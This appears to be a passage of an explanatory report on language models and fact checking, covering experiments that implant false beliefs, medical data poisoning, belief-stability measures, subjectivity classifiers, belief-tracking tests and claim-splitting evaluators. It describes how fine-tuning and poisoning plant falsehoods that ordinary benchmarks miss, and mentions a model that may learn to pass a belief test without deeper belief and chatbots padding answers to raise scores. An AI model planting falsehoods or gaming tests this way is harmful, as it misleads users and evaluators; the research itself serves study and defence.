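Tian and Rizoiu also tried to undo the false training about capitals. More training on text that left out the affected countries didn't help. The number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

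Training on the true statements worked much better, at least in direct tests. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B had originally been trained on the false statements alongside true ones. After correction, the model preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons and chose it on 82.7% of boards in the game. It still preferred the true capital less strongly than a corrected copy that had never been trained on the false statements.

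When the false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons but chose it on only 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Copies that had truthful training and then the same correction chose it on 88.4% of boards.

The corrected models answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was right. They chose the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so they hadn't gone back to the false claims. Before the correction, they had chosen the true capital on 81% to 94% of the game's boards. The correction itself therefore seems to have made them worse at the game, but only if they had earlier been trained on false claims.

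This shows that a repaired answer can hide other problems, but not how often that happens. The result comes from one small model and three training runs. In a similar experiment with Llama, the truthfully trained copies also got worse after correction, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of false training from that of more training.

### How deeply do models hold false claims?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that some learned falsehoods go much deeper than the capital experiments might suggest. They taught Llama 3.3 70B one false claim at a time, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and tested whether the model treated the claim like other things it had learned.

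The first tests had the model use the claim indirectly, in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In other tests, the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that made the claim, or had another model argue against the claim. They also used linear signals, like those in the experiments on separating true from false text, to check whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements.

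The results depended on how the researchers introduced the claim:

- When they put it in the prompt, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.
- When they edited the model's weights directly, it often learned one detail or consequence, but did badly on the tests overall.
- When they fine-tuned it on many varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages that assumed the claim was true, it usually used the claim in related tasks and defended it in arguments.

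The results also depended on how plausible the claim was. Fine-tuning worked well for believable claims about events and for technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. It worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that made it, so a single question could make the model seem either to believe the claim or to reject it.

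More reasoning did little to reveal the false claims. Slocum and colleagues had the reasoning model Qwen3-32B spend longer on six implanted claims and look for contradictions, but it changed its position while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. The claims were at least as firmly implanted in larger models as in smaller ones.

The researchers also added a notice to each training document stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the models could recognise the documents as false when asked. A web page that labels a myth as false may therefore still teach it to a model. However, these documents argued for the claim at length after the notice, which a good debunking page wouldn't do.

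A difference in training text may explain why models learned these claims more deeply than the false capitals. Tian and Rizoiu repeated short sentences built from a few templates, while Slocum and colleagues used long, varied documents with explanations and consequences. When Slocum and colleagues used paraphrases of one description instead, the model did about as well on direct questions but used the claim much less in related tasks, so direct questions alone would not have revealed the difference. Popular myths on the web are probably more like the varied documents, except that a corpus usually contains rebuttals too.

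### Measuring the stability of a belief

Slocum and colleagues tested claims they had implanted. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) proposes a way to measure how stable a model's belief is in claims it already accepts. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also considers "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is more fragile, because the model has not ruled out a contradictory claim.

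The measure starts with a claim *P* that the model accepts, and the set *X* of other claims that it accepts or leaves undecided. The stability of *P* is the share of claims in *X* that leave *P* above a threshold *t*:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\left|\{x \in X : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}\right|}{|X|}$$

Here Pr(*P* | *x*) is the model's support for *P* given *x*, and *t* is the lowest support among claims the model accepts. The researchers estimate these numbers from the model's internal activity when it reads a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*." If *X* contains 1,000 claims and 880 of them leave the support for *P* above *t*, the stability of *P* is 0.88.

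Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models from 2024 and 2025. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. By itself, support for a claim explained less than half of the variation in stability, so two equally strong beliefs can differ in how easily other claims disturb them.

The researchers then paired claims with similar support but different stability, and challenged the model's answer to each one three times. Support for the less stable claim changed more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The evidence for any one combination is weaker, because 24 of the 36 confidence intervals included zero. Changes in either direction counted, so a less stable claim did not necessarily lose support.

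Stability doesn't measure whether an answer is true. A well-supported myth could be very stable, and a model that keeps repeating a mistake when challenged would score well on resistance to challenge. The measure is more useful for finding correct answers that the model might change during a conversation.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the problem

Developers can't run tests like these on every fact, so they often rely on benchmarks with thousands of questions. A model can learn a small number of false claims with almost no change in its benchmark scores.

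The best-known example is *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025), which studied models whose training data contained medical misinformation. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens made the models more likely to produce harmful medical text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

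For comparison, documents linking vaccines to autism might make up about 0.002% of Dolma. Dolma also contains more than twice as many documents that oppose the claim, so we can't infer from the medical result how much harm the supporting documents do.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes a similar result for GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on false content about vaccines, the model scored 78.9% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 81.9% after fine-tuning on accurate content. When the false content was about medical tests, it scored slightly higher than the model fine-tuned on accurate content.

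Tian and Rizoiu taught Qwen3.5-9B that the spleen is on the right side of the body, when it is on the left. The model gave the false answer in all 12 direct tests of the spleen's position. Its MMLU score was only 0.2 points lower than that of a copy trained on the correct position. Only six of MMLU's 14,042 questions mention the spleen. Two of those ask where it is, and the model trained on the false position answered both correctly.

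Both versions scored about eight points below the original model. A developer who compared only the falsely trained model with the original would wrongly blame the drop on the falsehood.

### What an adequate audit would need

An audit has to start with particular claims, because an overall score can hide the false ones. For each claim, the auditor should ask direct questions in several wordings, including some that presuppose the falsehood. The model should both write its own answers and choose between options. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, Llama wrote 17 false statements about capitals, but in 10 of those cases it had assigned the true capital the higher probability.

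The auditor also needs tasks that depend on the fact without asking for it directly, such as writing a briefing, doing a calculation or making a choice. Someone has to read the results and check for each part of the false story, because a search for one number or name would have missed much of the bushfire misinformation. Challenging the model's answers would show whether they change easily. The auditor should repeat the same tests after any attempt to correct the model.

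To attribute a mistake to false training text, an auditor needs a comparison model trained the same way but on truthful text. This is practical for small models and short further training. Nobody is likely to repeat the pretraining of a leading commercial model for each suspicious claim, and outsiders can't do it at all. Outsiders can still detect a model's mistakes, but they usually can't tell which texts caused them.

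Reading a model's internal activity can add evidence, but it can't reliably identify the false claims a model has learned. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that these readings may reflect how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a standard reading classified many claims from the prompt as true, although the model often abandoned them under pressure.

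A more basic problem is that if a model has fully absorbed a falsehood, its internal activity may show no conflict with the claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the intermediate activity of small models. These words appeared when an ordinary model read a false claim, but not when the researchers had trained the model to accept it.

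Developers should also avoid using the audit to train the model. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for using false claims from its prompt without mentioning their source. Its scores on their main measure of belief rose, but they caution that this made the measure harder to trust, because the model might have learned to pass the test without believing the claims more deeply.

All of these tests require someone to suspect the claim first. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the one they had implanted. They think this worked because their synthetic documents used words expressing surprise unusually often. Writers who repeat a common myth usually present it as ordinary knowledge, so the same question would probably not reveal the myth.

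## How do models tell factual claims from opinions and beliefs?

Fact checking starts with claims that evidence can settle. Most writing mixes these with opinions and reports of what people believe, so a fact checker first has to tell them apart. If it mistakes an opinion for a factual claim, it will give a verdict on a matter of taste, and it may never check a factual claim that it takes for an opinion.

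Models can learn some of the difference between factual claims and opinions or beliefs from how people write. Developers can also teach it afterwards, with labelled sentences or a written definition.

### From word lists to trained classifiers

Opinions often contain evaluative adjectives such as "disgraceful", hedges such as "perhaps", or first-person phrases such as "I think". These cues are easy to count but unreliable. "I think the museum shuts at five" contains a first-person phrase, but anyone can check the closing time. "The state's budget is nothing like a credit card" has none of these cues, yet *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example of a subjective sentence.

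In *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles*, Antici, Galassi and colleagues (2023) compared several methods on sentences from political news. TextBlob, a program that relies on a word list, agreed with human annotators less than chance would predict, averaging −0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Researchers usually grade trained classifiers with the F1 score:

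$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision (*P*) is the share of sentences the classifier labels subjective that really are subjective, and recall (*R*) is the share of subjective sentences that it finds. Researchers calculate the F1 score for each label and average the two. The English test set had 106 objective and 113 subjective sentences. A classifier that called all of them objective would score 0.65 on objective sentences and 0 on subjective ones, for an average of 0.33.

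Two simple classifiers that learned a weight for each word scored 0.44 and 0.55, about the same as random labelling (0.50). A fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 0.75, or 0.80 when its training data included Italian sentences. BERT processes the whole sentence, so it can treat a word as a sign of opinion in one sentence but not in another.

### What "subjective" means in the labels

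CheckThat!, a yearly competition for fact-checking software, included a subjectivity task from 2023 to 2025. Following rules by Antici and colleagues, annotators marked a sentence as subjective if the writer gives a personal opinion, speculates to reach a conclusion, uses sarcasm, urges something, belittles someone, or uses a rhetorical figure to convey an opinion, and as objective otherwise.

"The mayor called the tram a disgrace" counts as objective because the writer only reports the mayor's opinion. "I am furious about the tram" also counts as objective, on the grounds that writers are the most reliable source on their own feelings. Earlier researchers had counted sentences like the second as subjective.

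The labels therefore describe how a sentence is written, not whether evidence could settle it. A false statement in neutral language counts as objective, while a writer's guess about next year's passenger numbers can count as subjective even though it can eventually be checked. Antici and colleagues intended "objective" for sentences from which a program can take information directly, and "subjective" for those that need more processing first. A fact checker that simply deleted the subjective sentences would be misusing the labels.

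### How well people make the distinction

Most Americans in the Pew Research Center survey did little better than guessing at telling factual statements from opinions, even in fairly clear cases. Sentences from real news articles are harder to classify, and trained annotators often disagree about them.

Antici and colleagues used seven annotators, all with a background in linguistics or computing. In a first trial with 270 sentences, their agreement was 0.40 on the same scale from chance to perfect. After the rules were refined, agreement was 0.51 on a final set of 1,049 sentences, and it rose to 0.83 once pairs of annotators had discussed their disagreements. The 0.83 figure shows that people can usually agree after discussion, but not that they would reach the same answer independently.

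A third annotator decided the 89 sentences on which a pair still disagreed, labeling 70 of them subjective. Such disputes affected 17% of the subjective sentences but only 3% of the objective ones.

In a trial with 70 sentences, annotators agreed less about which were subjective when they saw each sentence in context (0.38) than when they saw it alone (0.53). The researchers think an opinionated article made people more likely to call its ambiguous sentences subjective. The trial was small, so the difference could be due to chance, but the researchers used isolated sentences for the final set.

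### CheckThat! scores

The 2025 task covered nine languages, though Bulgarian supplied only training data. Here are the results for the other eight:

| Language | Best score | Organisers' baseline | Training sentences in this language | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.85 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.55 |
| Romanian | 0.81 | 0.65 | No | 0.30 |
| Italian | 0.81 | 0.69 | Yes | 0.53 |
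| English | 0.81 | 0.54 | Yes | 0.43 |
| Polish | 0.69 | 0.57 | No | One annotator |
| Arabic | 0.69 | 0.51 | Yes | 0.54 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.63 | No | One annotator |
| Greek | 0.51 | 0.42 | No | 0.36 |

The organisers measured agreement in slightly different ways for different languages, so small differences in the last column mean little.

In Greek, the best system hardly beat a program that calls every sentence objective. Such a program would have scored 0.45, since 236 of the 284 Greek test sentences were objective, and the baseline scored below that. A lack of Greek training sentences can't fully explain this, because the systems had no Romanian ones either and did well in Romanian.

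The same three people labelled the German test sentences in 2024 and 2025, but their agreement fell from 0.70 to 0.55. Some articles are evidently harder to label than others, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

There are no CheckThat! subjectivity scores for 2026. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2026 tasks as finding the scientific paper behind a social media post, checking claims about numbers and dates, and writing complete fact-checking articles.

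Classifiers from earlier years are still in use. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for checking online content that includes a classifier trained on the 2023 data. The classifier scored 0.87 in Turkish, 0.78 in English and 0.74 in German. The tool highlights subjective sentences and rates the whole text as objective, somewhat subjective or highly subjective. A user could easily take "objective" to mean accurate, but an invented story written in the style of a news agency would also be rated objective.

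### A written definition or labelled examples?

A large language model can also classify sentences without further training if the prompt explains the task. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025), in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, tested this on English sentences with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They compared it with a fine-tuned copy of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT:

| System | Score | Precision for "subjective" | Recall for "subjective" |
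|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.70 | 76% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | 0.54 | 32% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini, written rules | 0.66 | 46% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, rules and six examples | 0.76 | 69% | 60% |
| Five models voting | 0.79 | 77% | 59% |

When the short prompt asked only whether a sentence was objective or subjective, about two-thirds of the sentences the model called subjective were labelled objective. The longer prompt, which explained, for instance, that a direct quotation counts as objective and a speculation as subjective, raised the score by 0.12. Six labelled examples added another 0.10. The model evidently applied "subjective" more broadly than the CheckThat! rules do, so part of its low score came from the short prompt leaving out those rules.

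RoBERTa made the opposite mistake, missing 61% of the subjective sentences, though it was usually right when it labeled a sentence subjective. Most of its training sentences were objective, which may be why it applied the subjective label too rarely.

More elaborate prompts did little to improve the score. One setup used a copy of GPT-4o-mini to generate arguments that a sentence was subjective, another to generate arguments that it was objective, and a third to choose between them. It scored 0.77. Using 12 examples instead of six made no difference.

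Fine-tuned models ranked first in English and German, but a prompted model, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked first in Italian. Sahitaj, Li and colleagues (2025), in *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, gave it 14 written rules and no examples, and it scored 0.81. The same method ranked tenth in English, with 0.72.

Prompting may have an advantage when the training labels are poor. Elbouanani and colleagues won in Arabic by ten points with a group of mostly prompted models. They had found Arabic training sentences whose labels seemed to break the labelling rules, such as a report of official COVID figures labelled subjective and a call to unite against "the enemy" labelled objective. A fine-tuned model learns to repeat such mistakes, while a prompted model relies more on the definition it is given. When a native speaker on the team relabelled a small sample, their system's score rose from below 0.55 to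 0.65, so some of its apparent errors were labelling errors.

### What happens to a mixed sentence

The CheckThat! rules classify the whole sentence "The city's wasteful new tram cost £40 million" as subjective because "wasteful" is the writer's opinion. A fact checker that skipped subjective sentences would never check the cost, even though it is a factual claim.

A better approach is to remove the opinion and check the rest, "The city's new tram cost £40 million". This is what happens to each part of the meaning:

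| What the original sentence conveys | After removing "wasteful" |
|---|---|
| The city has a new tram | Kept |
| It cost £40 million | Kept |
| The city spent the money badly | Dropped |
| The writer's reasons for saying so | Lost |

Evidence alone can't settle whether the money was badly spent, because that depends on what else the city could have done with it and how much people value trams. The writer may still have had factual reasons for the judgement, such as that the tram carries few passengers or that the council rejected a cheaper bus route. Evidence could settle whether those are true, but the sentence doesn't state them, so the checker would have to find them elsewhere.

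The verdict can also mislead readers. If the accounts show that the tram cost £40 million, the shortened claim is supported, but a website that displays "supported" beside the original sentence will seem to confirm that the tram was wasteful. The checker should show readers exactly which claim it checked.

Opinions are often harder to cut out than a single adjective. Sahitaj and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says a man called Blanco "established himself" early in his career while working for a production company. They classified it with three different prompts:

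- With the 14 rules, o3-mini called the sentence objective because it reported a fact about his career.
- GPT-4.1-mini wrote an opinionated version and a neutral version, then judged which was closer in meaning to the original. It chose the neutral one, so the sentence counted as objective.
- GPT-4.1-mini also wrote an argument for each label and compared them. This time it called the sentence subjective, because people can disagree about what counts as being established.

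The neutral version kept only the claim that Blanco had worked for the company and left out his success there, arguably the main point of the sentence. A checker could confirm that claim from an employment record even if Blanco had failed at the job.

A filter that discards sentences for loaded language can also discard serious factual accusations. Sahitaj and colleagues looked at 20 sentences on which annotators had disagreed, and one contained the phrase "bribed by a globalist billionaire". "Globalist" is loaded, but whether someone took a bribe is a factual question.

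### Tests of checkability

Programs that check long chatbot answers need a rule for which statements to check. Rules in recent work differ in what they exclude and when they apply.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) first removes sentences that nobody could verify, such as subjective comments, commands and phrases that only guide the reader through the text. It keeps each remaining sentence whole at first, because splitting a sentence into small claims can change its meaning. It then lists the people, things and quantities in the sentence and records which ones the sentence connects. If all of them are connected and no two are more than three links apart, it checks the sentence in one step. Otherwise it checks each connection separately.

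The tram sentence shows a drawback of this method. A filter for subjective comments could drop the sentence because of "wasteful", which would also remove the claim about the cost. If the filter kept it, the connections would be simple (the city with the tram, the tram with £40 million), so the program would check the whole sentence at once, including "wasteful". It might then return "not enough evidence" because it found nothing to settle whether the tram was wasteful, even if the cost was easy to confirm.

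Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use a stricter test, which requires a claim to be objective, self-contained and independently verifiable. "The tram was wasteful" fails because it isn't objective, and "It cost £40 million" isn't self-contained because the reader can't tell what "it" is. "The city's new tram cost £40 million" would still need to name the city.

One training method requires a model to break its answer into separate claims. Each correct claim adds 0.4 points and each incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so ten correct claims score 4 points. But if a small language model judges that the claims as a whole are not verifiable enough, the answer scores −1, however many of them are correct. The model therefore learns to avoid writing opinions. The filter in *ElementCheck*, by contrast, only selects what to check and doesn't change the chatbot's answer.

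To pass a looser test, a claim only needs to contain enough information for someone to assess it. Many statements that sound like opinions pass, which matters for a study that compared how well models check facts and opinions.

### Are facts harder to check than opinions?

In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact checkers had reviewed between 2007 and 2024. They asked five models to label each claim "true", "false" or "no verdict", using only what the models had learned in training. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all now old.

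GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. Because it answered only 57% of them, the accuracy figure must exclude the claims it didn't answer. GPT-4o therefore gave the correct verdict on about 42% of the whole set.

All five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. GPT-4o was right on 65% of the factual claims it judged and 79% of the opinions. The gap was smallest for the smaller Llama model (57% and 67%) and largest for GPT-3.5 (58% and 77%). Saju and colleagues suggest that the models judge claims partly by tone and plausibility, which works better for opinions, while factual claims need specific knowledge.

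GPT-3.5 was right about 80% of the claims published after its training data ended, but only 66% of earlier ones. It couldn't have memorised fact checks of the later claims, so it may have used clues in their wording to judge them. But some of the later claims were about older events, and OpenAI may have updated the model with newer data.

### Do the labels support that conclusion?

In this study, GPT-3.5 labelled a claim as factual if it was presented as a verifiable statement, and as an opinion if it expressed personal beliefs, evaluations or subjective interpretations. It labelled 60% of the claims as opinions. But professional fact checkers had given every claim a verdict, and the researchers had already removed claims that did not contain enough information to assess. Most of the "opinions" were therefore probably factual claims in opinionated language, or mixed claims like the one about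 the tram, rather than statements that evidence cannot settle, such as "Cubist art is beautiful".

The researchers checked 50 of GPT-3.5's labels and agreed with 48. That is a good result, but with only 50 claims, the true accuracy could be from about 86% to 99%. The sample is also too small to measure accuracy well in each of the 30 languages.

Accuracy could also differ between opinions and facts because one group contains a larger share of false claims. Suppose a checker answers "false" to 80% of all claims at random. If 90% of the opinions and 60% of the facts are false, it will be right about 74% of the opinions but only 56% of the facts. This 18-point gap is about as large as the ones in the study.

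This is probably not the whole explanation for GPT-3.5. In a statistical model that controlled for the fact checkers' verdicts and features such as language and age, opinions still had 2.7 times the odds of a correct answer. That adjustment would have removed the gap in the example. The comparisons for the other four models don't include this adjustment.

It also does not deal with exaggeration. GPT-3.5 both labelled the claims and took part in the test. If it tended to label wild or emotional claims as opinions, and such claims are easy to recognise as false, then the opinions were easier to judge because they were less plausible. Saju and colleagues recommend testing the difference experimentally. An experiment could avoid this problem by comparing a model's verdicts on the same claim written as a fact and as an opinion, such as "The tram cost £40 million" and "I think the tram cost a scandalous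 £40 million".

In the study, five old models without web search had more trouble with claims that sounded factual. The study tested hardly any statements of taste or value, so it does not show that these are easier to check.

### When a user believes something false

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Do I believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome?" The correct answer is yes, even though the belief is false.

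Language models often make mistakes when asked whether a user holds a belief that the user has stated. In 2025, Suzgun and colleagues introduced KaBLE, a test that includes 1,000 such questions, half about true claims and half about false ones. Even capable models denied that the user held a belief more often when the belief was false. A chatbot that does this could take poor notes or misreport what a user told it earlier.

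*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim) repeated this part of KaBLE with 10 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. It used 18 phrasings, including "I believe", "I was told", "I am 80% confident" and "I seriously doubt". The models could answer "yes", "no" or "undeterminable", and "yes" was always correct.

When the user said "I believe", accuracy averaged 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims.

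We would expect this reversal if the models were judging the claim. Doubting a false claim is reasonable, so a model that checks the claim first will tend to say "yes, you doubt that", which is correct. If the claim is true, the model may answer "no" because there is no reason to doubt it.

Part of the gap for "I vaguely remember" may come from the meaning of "remember." In ordinary English, remembering something implies that it happened, so "no" is a defensible answer when the claim is false. People can be certain of false things, so this explanation doesn't apply to "I am certain."

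Accuracy also depended on how confident the user claimed to be. For the five largest models, it stayed at 73% or above when the user claimed to be between 0% and 80% confident. At 100%, it fell by 18 to 48 percentage points for false claims but by less than five for true ones. The models seem to have objected most when a user was completely sure of something false.

Accuracy varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. When "I believe" introduced a false claim, Gemma 3 27B was right 97% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 93%, but Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B only 33%. Qwen 3.5 is the newest of the three families, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

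### Confusion about the task

A model could fail these questions because it can't keep track of what the user believes, or because it judges whether the claim is true instead. To look for evidence, Nguyen and Salim had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sort 9,000 pieces of the tested models' written reasoning by method. In 43% of them, the tested model checked the facts. In one case, a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B replied that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and concluded that the answer was "no".

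When the claim was false, the models were right 25% of the time if they had checked the facts and 76% of the time if they had not. This doesn't prove that checking caused the errors, because some prompts may both encourage checking and be harder to answer.

The researchers therefore added an instruction to the prompt that required, permitted or forbade fact checking. These are the average accuracies for false claims:

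| What the user said | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy by 32 points for the four verbs in the first row. One extra sentence in the prompt is unlikely to have given the models an ability to track beliefs that they lacked. The improvement suggests, as the researchers also conclude, that the models could already track beliefs but often checked facts instead. The same instruction raised accuracy for true claims with these verbs from 86.2% to 94.5%.

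The instruction that forbade checking also told the model to answer the question about the user's "stated belief", which alone might help. All three instructions mentioned the stated belief, so comparing them is a fairer test of the ban. Accuracy was 24 points higher when models were told not to check than when they were free to choose, so most of the improvement probably came from the ban.

The results for "I seriously doubt" fit this explanation less well. If a model judges the claim instead of the belief, requiring it to check should help it confirm doubts about false claims, but accuracy fell by about eight points. Some models may have mixed up whether "no" referred to the claim or the belief.

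Nguyen and Salim also tried to change the behaviour by adjusting the models' attention, which determines how much each earlier word influences the next one a model writes. Weakening Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. None of the other nine models improved by more than about a point, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse.

### What the belief tests leave open

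Because "yes" was always the right answer, a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. The researchers changed the order of the options and got similar results, so the models weren't just choosing the first one. But that doesn't rule out a general tendency to say "yes", and the instruction not to check facts may have strengthened it. A question such as "I believe that X. Do I doubt that X?", where the answer is normally "no", would help show whether a model understands the question or just tends to agree. The researchers suggest a similar test for future work.

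The attention experiment included a check for this tendency. When asked whether the false claims were true, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "no" 80% of the time after the change, compared with 83% before, so it had not just started agreeing more. There was no such check for the written instructions.

All the questions came from one set of claims, and each conversation had a single turn. The experiments also left out closed models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. We therefore don't know whether the instruction would keep working through a long conversation, or whether the best current chatbots need it.

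Multiple-choice answers also make the task stranger than a normal conversation, where a chatbot can acknowledge a false belief and correct it by saying, "Yes, you told me you believe that, but the Eiffel Tower is in Paris." An instruction never to check facts would make chatbots less likely to correct such mistakes, and they already let many false claims pass when people include them in work requests.

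## Where do automated fact checkers go wrong when they look for evidence?

Once a checker has found a factual claim, it has to work out what the claim means, search for evidence and decide whether the evidence agrees with the claim. It can go wrong at any of these steps, even if every document it reads is accurate. For example, a checker might be given the claim "The 2008 bank rescue cost US taxpayers $700 billion."

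### One claim, several verdicts

The sentence claims that there was a bank rescue in 2008 and that it cost taxpayers $700 billion. Nobody disputes the first claim, so the checker should focus on the second.

The checker then has to decide what the words in the claim refer to. "The 2008 bank rescue" probably means the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress created that October. But TARP also helped carmakers and homeowners, so the checker has to decide whether to count that money. "Cost" could mean the amount Congress authorised, the amount the Treasury paid out, or the loss that remained after repayments and other income.

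Official figures for each reading come from GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023), a summary by the US government's auditor, and from CBO (2024), the Congressional Budget Office's final report on the programme.

| Meaning of "cost" | Official figure | Verdict on "$700 billion" |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised in 2008 | $700 billion | Supported |
| Authorised after a 2010 law lowered the limit | $475 billion | Refuted |
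| Paid out in total | $443.5 billion | Refuted |
| Net cost of the whole programme | $31.1 billion | Refuted |
| Net cost of support for financial institutions | A gain of $9 billion | Refuted |

Much of the money went out as loans and investments, and people don't normally count money they got back as a cost. "Cost" therefore most naturally means net cost, and "refuted" is the best verdict. But $700 billion is a real figure that the claim misuses, so a checker could also defend "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking", the AVeriTeC verdict for misleading claims.

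For some claims, the choice of programme matters more than the meaning of "cost". "Taxpayers lost money on the bank rescue" is true of TARP as a whole but false of its support for financial institutions. The totals also depend on what the accounts include. TARP lost $15.2 billion on the insurer AIG, but the Treasury sold other AIG shares it had received outside TARP for $17.5 billion. Counting that sale would cut TARP's net cost to about $13.6 billion.

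The official estimate also kept changing, which complicates the search. According to HousingWire, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) lowered it from $66 billion to $25 billion and then $19 billion within a few reports. It was back up to $32 billion in CBO's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2012). All of these estimates refute the $700 billion figure, so the dates hardly matter here, but the dates would matter for the claim that the rescue cost $25 billion. A checker would find support for that claim in the Los Angeles Times article *TARP program to cost U.S. taxpayers $25 billion, CBO says* (2010), but the final report refutes it.

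Finally, the checker has to weigh what it found. Most of these pages also mention $700 billion, the amount Congress first authorised, so a checker that looked for matching words and numbers could mistake them for support. The checker should also state which meaning it checked, for example: "Refuted. Congress authorised up to $700 billion, but the final cost after repayments was about $31 billion."

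### Scoring long answers claim by claim

Researchers use similar steps to grade long chatbot answers, which may contain dozens of claims. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits an answer into short claims and compares each one with Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the evidence supports:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

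Many later evaluators follow the same plan, known as decompose-then-verify, though some search the web instead of Wikipedia.

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Congress created TARP in October 2008, and it cost taxpayers $700 billion." A program might split this into three claims: that Congress created TARP, that it did so in October 2008, and that TARP cost taxpayers $700 billion. The first two are true, so the answer scores 67%. If the program also lists "TARP was a government programme", "TARP began in 2008" and "TARP began in October", the same answer scores five out of six, or 83%.

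A chatbot could raise its score in the same way by padding its answers with obvious facts. The formula also gives the month the same weight as the cost, although readers probably care much more about the cost.

Splitting can also change the meaning of a claim. "After repayments, TARP cost $31.1 billion" might become "TARP cost $31.1 billion". A checker that found the $443.5 billion figure might refute it. A careless split could also turn "Critics warned that TARP would cost $700 billion" into a claim about the actual cost.

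In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) compared how finely several methods split text into claims. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, FActScore's method produced about 11 claims from a single sentence, while VeriScore, a 2024 method that extracts only verifiable claims, produced fewer than three.

Splitting a sentence into more claims gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. In these sentence tests, a sentence counted as supported only if all of its claims were supported. Suppose the checker recognises each true claim 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It will then pass 90% of true sentences with two claims (0.95²), but only 57% of those with 11 (0.95¹¹). Real mistakes are not independent, so the true gap is probably smaller.

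Across six test settings, FActScore's splits gave an average F1 score of 65.5 out of 100 and VeriScore's gave 69.8. A splitter that Magomere and colleagues trained reached 71.8. Splitting too little didn't help either. A method that averaged only 1.66 claims per text scored 65.9, although it used different models, so the comparison is imperfect.

Before writing any claims, the trained splitter finds the part of the sentence that evidence could confirm or refute and rewrites it to make sense on its own. It also records relationships such as cause, timing, negation and who said what, so that the claims can preserve them.

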